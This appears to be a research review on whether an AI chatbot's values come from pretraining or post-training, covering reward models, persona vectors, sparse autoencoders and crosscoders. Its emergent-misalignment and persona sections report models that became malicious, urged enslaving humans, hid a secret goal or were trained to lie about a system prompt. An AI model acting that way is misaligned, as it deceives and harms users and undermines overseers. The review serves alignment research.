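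Suppose a base model, asked for the greatest thing ever, gives "Love" a probability of 0.30 and "Freedom" 0.05, a ratio of 6 to 1. If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio is still 6 to 1 after training. If training eliminated every other answer, the probabilities would rise to about 0.86 and 0.14, but the ratio would stay the same. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty doesn't change the ratio between equally rewarded answers, because $\beta$ only scales the difference in reward, which is zero here.

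A small difference in reward is enough to remove the preference. The two answers become equally likely when the reward for "Freedom" is higher by $\beta \ln 6$, which is about 0.18 when $\beta = 0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges would then choose "Freedom" over "Love" about 54.5% of the time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result in terms of the judges: if a share $p$ of them prefers $y_1$, ideal training multiplies the starting ratio by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. If 60% chose "Freedom", the tuned model would favour it by nearly 10 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, 86% of the judges would have to choose "Freedom" for the two answers to become equally likely.

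In this idealised model, a starting preference persists chiefly where no preference pair is relevant to the choice or where the judges split evenly. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to concepts. If the rewarded properties are independent of one another, the reward is a sum with one term per concept, and a concept on which preferred and rejected answers do not differ contributes nothing. A dataset could therefore completely change a model's tone without changing how it ranks love and freedom.

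Preference training usually starts from an SFT checkpoint, so the 6 to 1 ratio comes from pretraining only if SFT has not changed it.

### Why real preferences may be harder to shift

Whole replies are harder to shift than single words. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small per-token differences compound. If two replies differ in log-probability by an average of 0.5 per token, over 100 tokens one is $e^{50}$ times as likely as the other under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, reversing that requires a reward difference of more than 5, which corresponds to judges preferring the less likely reply more than 99% of the time.

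Chen and colleagues expressed this as a threshold on the loss, which DPO reduces during training. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If the pair prefers "Freedom" to "Love", the loss has to fall only to 0.61 before the model is at least as likely to produce "Freedom" as "Love". For the 100-token replies, it has to fall below 0.007. The pairs that were hardest to learn were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

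They also measured how often DPO reverses a ranking in practice, using a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. By the time a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights reached its best score on held-out data, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it originally ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Four publicly available tuned models ranked pairs correctly 19 to 59 percentage points less often than the ideal formula predicts. Starting preferences can therefore persist even where the data contradict them. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and how a model ranks two fixed texts is only indirect evidence of what it will write.

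Human raters may also reinforce a base model's existing preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared overall helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Answers to which base models assigned higher probability tended to get higher ratings. If the reward includes a term $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for this tendency, the ideal tuned model raises the starting probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, two equally good answers whose probabilities started at a ratio of 6 to 1 would end at 36 to 1. The paper's estimates of $\alpha$ are larger (0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model), but they come from a helpfulness scale and cannot be used directly in the formula.

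This sharpening is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can also be too diverse, depending on the model and dataset. Sharpening also doesn't easily explain why Gemma and Llama differ, because if judges find "Love" the more familiar answer, their ratings push both models towards it. A taste for familiar text better explains preferences that most base models share.

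GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from the formula. They raised the reward of good but initially unlikely answers just enough to offset their lower starting probability, which in the example means adding 0.18 to "Freedom". The tuned models gave more varied answers of at least equal quality. This is good evidence that the starting probabilities had been keeping the unlikely answers rare after tuning.

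### How a reward model can inherit a value

None of this explains the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that Christian and colleagues trained. A reward model does not generate text, and its training normally has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the bias must reach the score in some other way.

To make a reward model, developers usually replace the part of the language model that predicts the next token with a "head", a single list of weights $u$. The reward is

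$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y),$$

where $h(x,y)$ is the network's final vector for the prompt and answer, called the hidden state. Preference training has to learn $u$ from nothing, but the network that produces $h$ already exists.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what happens if training changes only the head. One training step on a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ changes the reward of any other answer $y'$ by an amount proportional to

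$$h(x',y') \cdot \big(h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\big).$$

Training on a preference pair raises an answer's reward if its hidden state is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. Suppose a pair prefers a warm reply to a curt one, and the data never mention love or freedom. In one model, this difference in similarity might be 0.8 for "Love" and 0.2 for "Freedom", and in another 0.3 and 0.4. The same pair would then train the first reward model to favour "Love" and the second to favour "Freedom". When the data have no bearing on a choice, a reward model extrapolates rather than scoring the answers equally, and the hidden states it started with determine which answer it favours.

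Razin and colleagues derived this for fixed hidden states, but their experiments, which trained all the weights, gave results consistent with it. They trained models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree, using four hand-written replies of each kind. Reward models ranked the original replies perfectly, as did models trained with the DPO objective, which were scored by how far training had raised each reply's probability. On paraphrases, the reward models still ranked essentially all replies correctly, but the DPO models ranked only about 2% correctly. Reward models thus generalise through the meaning encoded in their hidden states. It is still a conjecture that the preference for agency or communion arises in the same way.

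DPO behaves differently in the simplified setting, where the answers are single words and the hidden states are fixed. Each step changes the output weights of only the two words in the pair, so if neither "Love" nor "Freedom" appears in the training pairs, the ratio of their probabilities stays at exactly 6 to 1.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model combines both influences. Suppose a Llama-based reward model scores "Freedom" higher than "Love" by 0.3, purely through extrapolation. With $\beta = 0.1$, a language model that began at 6 to 1 for "Love" would end at more than 3 to 1 for "Freedom". The tuned model would then have a value from Llama's pretraining rather than its own. This is why Christian and colleagues argue that correcting the bias that comes through the penalty would solve only half the problem.

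### Inside reward models

Some researchers have begun to identify the features that reward models use. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built SARM, a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each meant to represent one feature. The team trained the SAE on middle-layer activations from Llama 3 models, using about a billion tokens of ordinary web text and no preference data. They then froze the SAE, discarded the later layers of the Llama models, and trained the earlier layers and a scoring head on the Skywork preference pairs that Christian and colleagues also used.

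GPT-4o described each feature based on the texts that activated it. One feature responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Both were more active in answers that people preferred. Changing the head's weights on a set of safety features shifted the rewards on the targeted data and hardly affected them elsewhere. SARM also outperformed conventional reward models on a standard benchmark.

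A good reward model can therefore be little more than a new weighting of features learned from general text. This supports the idea that reward models inherit features, but SARM's design partly forces the result, because its score can depend only on what the autoencoder represents, a restriction ordinary reward models don't have. The layers below the autoencoder also continued to train, so a feature may respond to different texts than it did before.

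*SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model, finds features related to safety, and uses them to choose which preference data to corrupt or clean. This is closer to how developers use reward models, but finding a feature after preference training does not show that it came from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues suspect that, in the reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, a term that preserves the ability to write text also preserved the models' bias. Inherited features could also explain this effect. Those models kept the original language head, which predicts the next token, and their hidden states must still support that prediction. Training therefore cannot freely discard whatever distinguishes "Love" from "Freedom" as a likely next word, and the reward head can continue to use that distinction. However, the term protects only the features, not the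 weight the reward head gives them, so it could preserve the concept of freedom without preserving a preference for it. Training reward models on the same data with this term at several strengths would test whether it preserves the bias.

### How much preference training changes the weights

Christian and colleagues limited the size of the update in their runs. With LoRA, a layer uses $W + BA$, where $W$ is the original weight matrix and $B$ and $A$ are the small added ones. At rank 32, which they used, the update to a matrix with 3,000 rows and columns has 192,000 trainable numbers instead of 9 million. The update depends on only 32 directions in the layer's input, and the layer processes the rest of the input as before. They also used a small learning rate ($10^{-5}$) and went through the data only twice. All this may have helped the bias survive. But low rank only limits how many things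 training can change, and one direction is enough to reverse the effect of one feature, so training could still change a particular value.

Full fine-tuning has no such limit, yet it also leaves many weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-weight version. Across all ten models compared, which were trained with DPO or one of several other preference and reinforcement-learning methods, the unchanged share ranged from 68.5% to 96%. After SFT it was only 6% to 15%. This fits the behavioural evidence that SFT changes values more than preference training does.

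Some of the weights may appear unchanged because of rounding. The checkpoints use bfloat16, a number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so smaller changes disappear when the model is saved. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

The changes were spread over nearly all the layers and were not low-rank. In the 8-billion-weight Tulu model, the average rank of the updates was 99.8% of the maximum, so LoRA is an imperfect stand-in for full fine-tuning. But rank counts every direction in which a matrix changes, however slightly, and scattered changes to individual weights usually produce a nearly full rank. Most of the effect could still be concentrated in a few directions.

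The penalty for leaving the starting model hardly affected how many weights changed, despite its central role in the formula. In one reinforcement-learning method, about 70% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 69% without it. The similarity of the training answers to what the model would already write mattered more. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7%. Preference training therefore does not always produce a small update.

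The starting model also influences which weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. One possible explanation is that preference training mostly strengthens or weakens existing features because that is easier than building new ones. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues argue that if a model hardly ever shows a trait after SFT, later training is very unlikely to teach it without damaging other abilities. But nobody has shown that the individual weights that changed in both runs belong to features for values. Even a change to 5% of the weights, spread over every layer, could alter every activation in the network.

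### Where each explanation says to look

| Explanation | Where to look | What to expect there |
|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | The tuned language model, where it computes the probabilities of the next token | Training has changed the log-probabilities of "Love" and "Freedom" by the same amount |
| Inherited reward features | The reward model's final hidden state and its head | The head gives weight to a direction that separates the two words and that already existed in the base model |
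| Limited update | The difference between the weights before and after training | The update has little effect on the directions that carry the value |

Swapping the components would help separate the first two explanations. Researchers could take two starting models, one favouring "Love" and one favouring "Freedom", and train each against two reward models, one built on each model family. If the preference in the four tuned models follows the starting model, the next step is to examine the language model itself. If it follows the reward model, researchers could remove the direction in the reward model's hidden states that separates the two words, then repeat the training. This should weaken the preference.

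The third explanation can be tested without swapping. If it is correct, raising the LoRA rank or learning rate while holding the starting model and preference data fixed should shrink the inherited bias, and the update should increasingly affect the directions that carry it. If the bias stays the same as the update grows, the size of the update was not what preserved it.

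## What does a pretrained model contain that could become a value?

All three explanations assume that the base model contains something for preference training to preserve. It is not obvious what that could be, because a base model will continue a cruel landlord's letter as readily as a kind nurse's diary, and the values it expresses change with the document. But it has learned how people with different priorities write and behave. Researchers have looked for this knowledge mainly in the form of character traits, such as malice or sycophancy. Some traits are values in the sense used here because they involve ranking one thing above another, as a sycophantic character puts approval above candour. Other traits, such as a sense of humour, need not involve any such ranking.

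### Extracting a trait direction

The usual tool is the persona vector, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for instruction-tuned models, using a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) to bring out a trait. Base models have had no training in following such instructions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore recast the method as text about a character called Alex. For the trait "evil" in Olmo 3 7B, it works like this:

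1. The researchers write five pairs of descriptions. In one pair, Alex either intends to cause harm or has "a strong ethical compass".
2. The model reads a description and continues a situation, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Twenty situations and five evil descriptions give 100 continuations, and the opposite descriptions give a second set.
3. Another language model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discard any that fall short on either score.
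4. At one layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining continuation, and then over all the continuations in each set.
5. They subtract the second average from the first:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

The choice of layer matters. Middle-to-late layers tend to work best for steering traits, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 or 20.

The last step is to check that the vector does something. The researchers add it to the residual stream while the model continues 20 new situations, ten times each:

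$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the model's own vectors at that layer, so $c = 0.1$ means that steering adds a vector a tenth of that length. The finished base model's continuations averaged 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering, and steering raised that average by 11.2 points. The standard deviation was 26.5, more than twice the average rise, so steering probably made a minority of continuations much more evil and left most nearly unchanged.

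Subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as Alex's name and the wallet, but keeps everything that differs. If evil characters talk more about money, the vector will partly represent money. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided much of this problem by running a model on the same response twice, once after an instruction that presents the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that presents the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, the difference reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf also extracted directions for writing style this way, and about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

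The model also has more than one "evil" direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from short stories. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), yet each vector also made the model more evil in the other formats. This complicates any comparison between a base model and its tuned version, because the two usually need different prompts, and changing the prompt can change the vector's direction even if the model stays the same.

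### When the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction at 17 points in Olmo 3's pretraining and obtained working vectors within the first 0.22% of it, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The evil vector had nearly its full effect by then, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is common and simple online, whereas jokes take more skill. The method needs coherent text, so the directions may have existed even earlier. They existed long before midtraining, so the examples of assistant behaviour that Olmo's developers added at that stage did not create them.

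The directions kept changing during training, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Early vectors still brought out the traits in the finished Instruct model, though later ones generally had more effect. The researchers conclude that post-training inherits these directions rather than building new ones. That seems reasonable for Olmo, although steering shows only that a model responds to a direction, not that its ordinary answers depend on it.

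The results for a second model, Apertus 8B, fit the conclusion less well. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working on its Instruct version. But vectors for evil, the trait that appeared earliest in Olmo, had almost no effect if they came from before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens.

Persona vectors can show when a trait appeared in training, but only if someone thought to look for that trait. Crosscoders can find features that nobody specified. They learn one set of features shared across several checkpoints, with a separate direction for each feature in each checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints around sudden changes in the model's activations or grammatical ability. For example, Pythia's accuracy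 at subject-verb agreement rose from chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

They then estimated how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint. After a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are" and the wrong one is "is". Let $m$ be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. The feature's indirect effect, $\text{IE}$, is how much $m$ rises when the researchers set the feature to zero. Its relative effect at checkpoint $c$ is

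$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_k |\text{IE}_k|}.$$

In Pythia, features tied to particular word fragments generally gave way to features for broader categories during training. A feature for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the same points, so it became useful only late in training.

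All of these features are linguistic, but the method doesn't require one answer to be right. The same calculation could compare "Freedom" and "Love" as continuations of a sentence about the greatest thing ever, which would show when each feature began to favour one over the other. Neither study has measured when a preference of this kind emerges. Bayazit and colleagues followed grammar, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed the ability to portray a trait when prompted or steered, with sycophancy the closest trait to a value.

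A model's answers can be an unreliable guide to when a representation formed. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a hidden state that Pythia 1B computed early in training for "The keys to the cabinet". This state favoured "is" when combined with the model's output weights from that time, but "are" when combined with those from the end of training. The hidden state already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the output weights could not yet use it correctly. In Pythia, the output weights reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. If "Freedom" overtook "Love" in the model's answers during that period, the change might have come from the output weights while the underlying representation was older.

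### The assistant among other characters

A chatbot's values belong to a whole character rather than to one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the space of characters in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "leviathan", and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. They then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a vector for each character.

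Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation. The first ranged from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The models' default assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, but after steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

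The researchers tested whether this space predates fine-tuning by feeding the Gemma instruct model's answers to the Gemma base model and repeating the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when given the same text, but not that it would write them that way itself.

The arrangement is not specific to Gemma either, since the order of the roles along the first direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of the three instruct models, none of which descends from another. A model probably learns from almost any large body of human writing that consultants resemble reviewers more than ghosts. Such a representation comes from pretraining but would hardly change with different pretraining, so it cannot by itself explain why one model family favours freedom and another favours love.

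A second experiment did find differences. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant produced more characters who were therapists or consultants in both models, fewer with a religious purpose, and more with traits like "friendly" and "kind". But Gemma's characters became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

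So the two base models seem to associate different traits with a helpful professional. Part of the difference may come from the axes, which the researchers extracted from models that Google and Meta had tuned separately. The difference also doesn't closely match the results of Christian and colleagues, who found that Llama-based reward models lean towards agency and Gemma-based ones towards communion. In the larger models that Lu and colleagues studied, the traits closest to Llama's default assistant included "diplomatic", "generous" and "supportive", while Gemma's included "calm" and "methodical".

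### When narrow training calls up a character

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of fine-tuning that seems to draw on an existing character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers called for enslaving humans. When the training requests said the code was for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

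In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, and it learned 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at any token. They ran the fine-tuned and original chat models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their activity. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

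One of these, called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it largely suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. That activity had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

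To interpret the feature, the team searched WebText, an open collection of web pages, for the passages that activated it most. These were mostly quotations from morally questionable people. In one, two airmen from the Second World War joke about firing on mansions. Another lists sexist remarks by politicians and students. In chat data, the feature responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that cast the model as an unscrupulous character. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

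This is strong evidence that the feature was present in the base model, because the autoencoder learned it from that model's activations. It is also good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the feature, since subtracting it changed the behaviour that fine-tuning had produced. A reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward it for incorrect advice. A reward is a single number, which is far too little information to describe a malicious character, so the description was probably already in the model.

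The method favours this conclusion, though, because an autoencoder trained on a base model can describe a tuned model only in terms of features the base model had. If fine-tuning had also created a new feature, it would not appear in the ranking.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open instruction-tuned models and asked what kind of pretraining text might have produced the features. About a fifth of the features they selected could induce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning on bad advice raised it to at most 35%. For each of these features, the researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated it. Fan pages about villains, accounts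 of domination and abuse, and cynical opinion pieces ranked near the top.

Vetter and colleagues also tested whether training a model on such documents again could cause misalignment. Human-written documents reformatted as answers to questions did not, producing at most 4.6% misaligned answers, with 32% of answers incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. Pairs inspired by random documents produced 4.0% under the same settings. The effect therefore depends on both the content of the training data and its form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing character to the assistant role rather than teach a new one. They can't confirm where the character came from, because the developers of the four models have not released their pretraining data, and a document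 that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

Nadaf tested how far misalignment depends on such a character in Qwen2.5 14B. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the untouched instruct model made up to 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing the reckless-speaker directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so there may have been nothing left to spread to other topics. Nadaf extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model and leaves open whether they came from pretraining.

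*Persona-model collapse* is a rival explanation of the same phenomenon. On this view, harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than simply moving the assistant towards a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on the harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in character the way the base model does. If the assistant still turns malicious, a shift between characters is enough to explain the change.

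### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) generalizes from cases like this. In its account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems of science fiction. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. The three Anthropic researchers credit the idea to earlier writers and aim to collect the evidence for it.

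In its strictest form, the account treats fine-tuning as a Bayesian update about who is speaking. If $c$ is a possible character for the Assistant, then training it to answer $x$ with $y$ changes the weight on $c$ according to

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose a model initially assigns 98% probability to a conscientious assistant, 1.5% to a careless one and 0.5% to a malicious one. Suppose they would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 1%, 30% and 50% of the time, respectively. One training example with insecure code changes the probabilities to 58%, 27% and 15%. A second changes them to 4%, 50% and 46%. The malicious character's other traits then become more likely too, including its views on enslaving humans. If the request asks for insecure code to use in a class, all three characters would supply it, so the example hardly changes the probabilities. This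 matches what Betley and colleagues saw.

Marks and colleagues cite other behaviour that is hard to explain without characters from pretraining. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. No developer would have rewarded either response. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers.

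The account also predicts how training affects values. If a developer keeps a chatbot's system prompt confidential by training it to reply that it has none, the chatbot should become more willing to lie elsewhere, because an honest character would not say that. Training it to reply that it can't share the prompt should not have this effect. Adding admirable AI characters to the pretraining text should improve the eventual assistant, and Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which it did. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) argues that if post-training only selects, a researcher should be able to learn a great deal about a tuned model by questioning its base model.

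### Can post-training build something new?

The strict Bayesian version is probably too strong, as Marks and colleagues accept. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to assign an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

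New information about the Assistant's character should not change the model's prediction of how a user's coin lands, so post-training evidently let the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant does not write. The preference for harmless tasks may still come from a character learned in pretraining, but that character does not explain the preference's influence on the coin.

Researchers don't yet know whether post-training teaches models much that is new, even for abilities, which are easier to measure than values. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They think selection could explain less as developers scale up post-training, but they are uncertain. They did not notice the selection account becoming a worse guide to chatbot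 behavior in 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also warn that researchers may be better able to interpret features that come from pretraining, in which case tools such as sparse autoencoders would make inheritance look more common than it is.

Fine-tuning could also build a new value entirely from parts the pretrained model already contains. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained to keep users engaged that learns to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. None of the characters need care about engagement, but the system as a whole would favour it. A search for an "engagement" feature in the base model's characters would miss this value, because it would lie in the mechanism that chooses among them.

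The characters available for selection need not come from pretraining either. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes assistants that absorb quirks from human characters they resemble, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. Probably no one in the pretraining text behaved this way. The assistant still seems to learn by analogy with a character, as Marks and colleagues would expect, but the character's odd habit comes from the later data. A value could likewise depend on pretrained mechanisms for representing people without itself coming from pretraining.

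The account is also hard to refute. When a chatbot does something no human character would do, such as insisting that 3 + 5 is not 8 and then correcting itself, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but because this explanation is available, few individual failures can count against the theory. Predictions about the effects of a particular training set, like the one about system prompts, are a better test.

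### From characters to values

There is less evidence about how base models represent anything closer to values. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotions from base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned ones, and that fine-tuning rearranges these representations without creating them. A model that favours kindness presumably needs to recognise distress, so representations of emotion are a plausible ingredient of a value. But most large models probably have them, as with the arrangement of consultants and ghosts.

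How traits go together could vary more from one model to the next. For example, 80% of warm characters and 40% of curt ones might put family before independence in one base model, while the figures are reversed in another trained on different text. If half the characters in each model are warm and half are curt, both models favour family 60% of the time, and a test of their answers would find no difference. Both models could then be given the same preference training, which rewards a warm tone and never mentions family. If that training simply selects the warm characters, the first model will favour family 80% of the time and the second 40%.

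The resulting difference would be inherited in the full sense, since it depends on pretraining and would change with the pretraining text. It would also fit the finding that two models can end up with different values after training on identical preference data, though nobody has shown that Gemma and Llama differ for this reason. Both models have "warmth" and "family" features, so researchers would need to look for a difference in how closely the two are connected.

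*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of a difference that the base model's answers barely reveal. The researchers added text about a desired persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the difference between the models appeared only after a fine-tuning stage that tied the persona to the assistant role. A researcher who tested only the base models' answers could easily have concluded that the added text had taught the model nothing.

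## How can a feature be followed from the base model to the tuned one?

A value can be almost undetectable in a base model's answers and still appear after fine-tuning, so researchers have to trace it through the model's internal representations. They need to find the feature that represents the value in the base model, then find the same feature in the tuned model. The second step is harder because nothing inside a network labels its features.

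### Why separate dictionaries do not line up

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and comparing their dictionaries, the sets of directions they learn, can show differences that fine-tuning didn't cause. Each autoencoder starts from different random numbers, so feature 4,127 in one is unrelated to feature 4,127 in the other. They also divide concepts differently. Suppose the base model's dictionary has a single feature for freedom, active on 1,000 passages, while the tuned model's has one for political freedom, active on 600 of those passages, and one for free time, active on the other 400. The best match covers only 60% of the original feature's passages, so fine-tuning appears to have narrowed the concept, even though two dictionaries trained on the same model could differ in the same way.

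Matching features by their descriptions doesn't help much. A large dictionary may well contain several features that someone could reasonably label "freedom", so a researcher looking for a match will probably find one.

The simplest remedy is to use one dictionary for both models. Wang and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on the GPT-4o base model and ran it on the model's fine-tuned versions. This works as long as fine-tuning leaves the features' representations roughly unchanged. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains that further training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. Either change may cause whatever reads the feature to misread it.

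A dictionary trained on the base model can miss a feature that the tuned model still uses. Suppose the dictionary counts a feature as active only when its reading exceeds 0.6. If fine-tuning rotates a feature of strength 1 by 60 degrees, the reading falls to 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) and the dictionary outputs zero. The tuned model's later layers may have adjusted to the new direction and still use the feature fully. Taras Kutsyk, who has studied how well dictionaries transfer between models, similarly argues in an online comment that similar activity shows that a feature is present in both models, but inactivity in one doesn't show that it is absent there.

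A base-model dictionary also has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates, which is why Wang and colleagues' method favours finding inheritance.

### One dictionary trained on both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for both models at once. Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders in 2024, and Bayazit and colleagues used them to follow grammar through pretraining. To compare a base model with its tuned version, researchers run both on the same text $x$ and record the vectors at one layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{tuned}}$. An encoder reads both vectors and gives each feature $i$ one activation, $f_i(x)$, which is zero for most features on any given text. Each feature has two directions, one per model, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild both vectors:

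$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

The $b$ terms are constants. Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the activations sparse:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{tuned}} - \hat h^{\text{tuned}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert\right).$$

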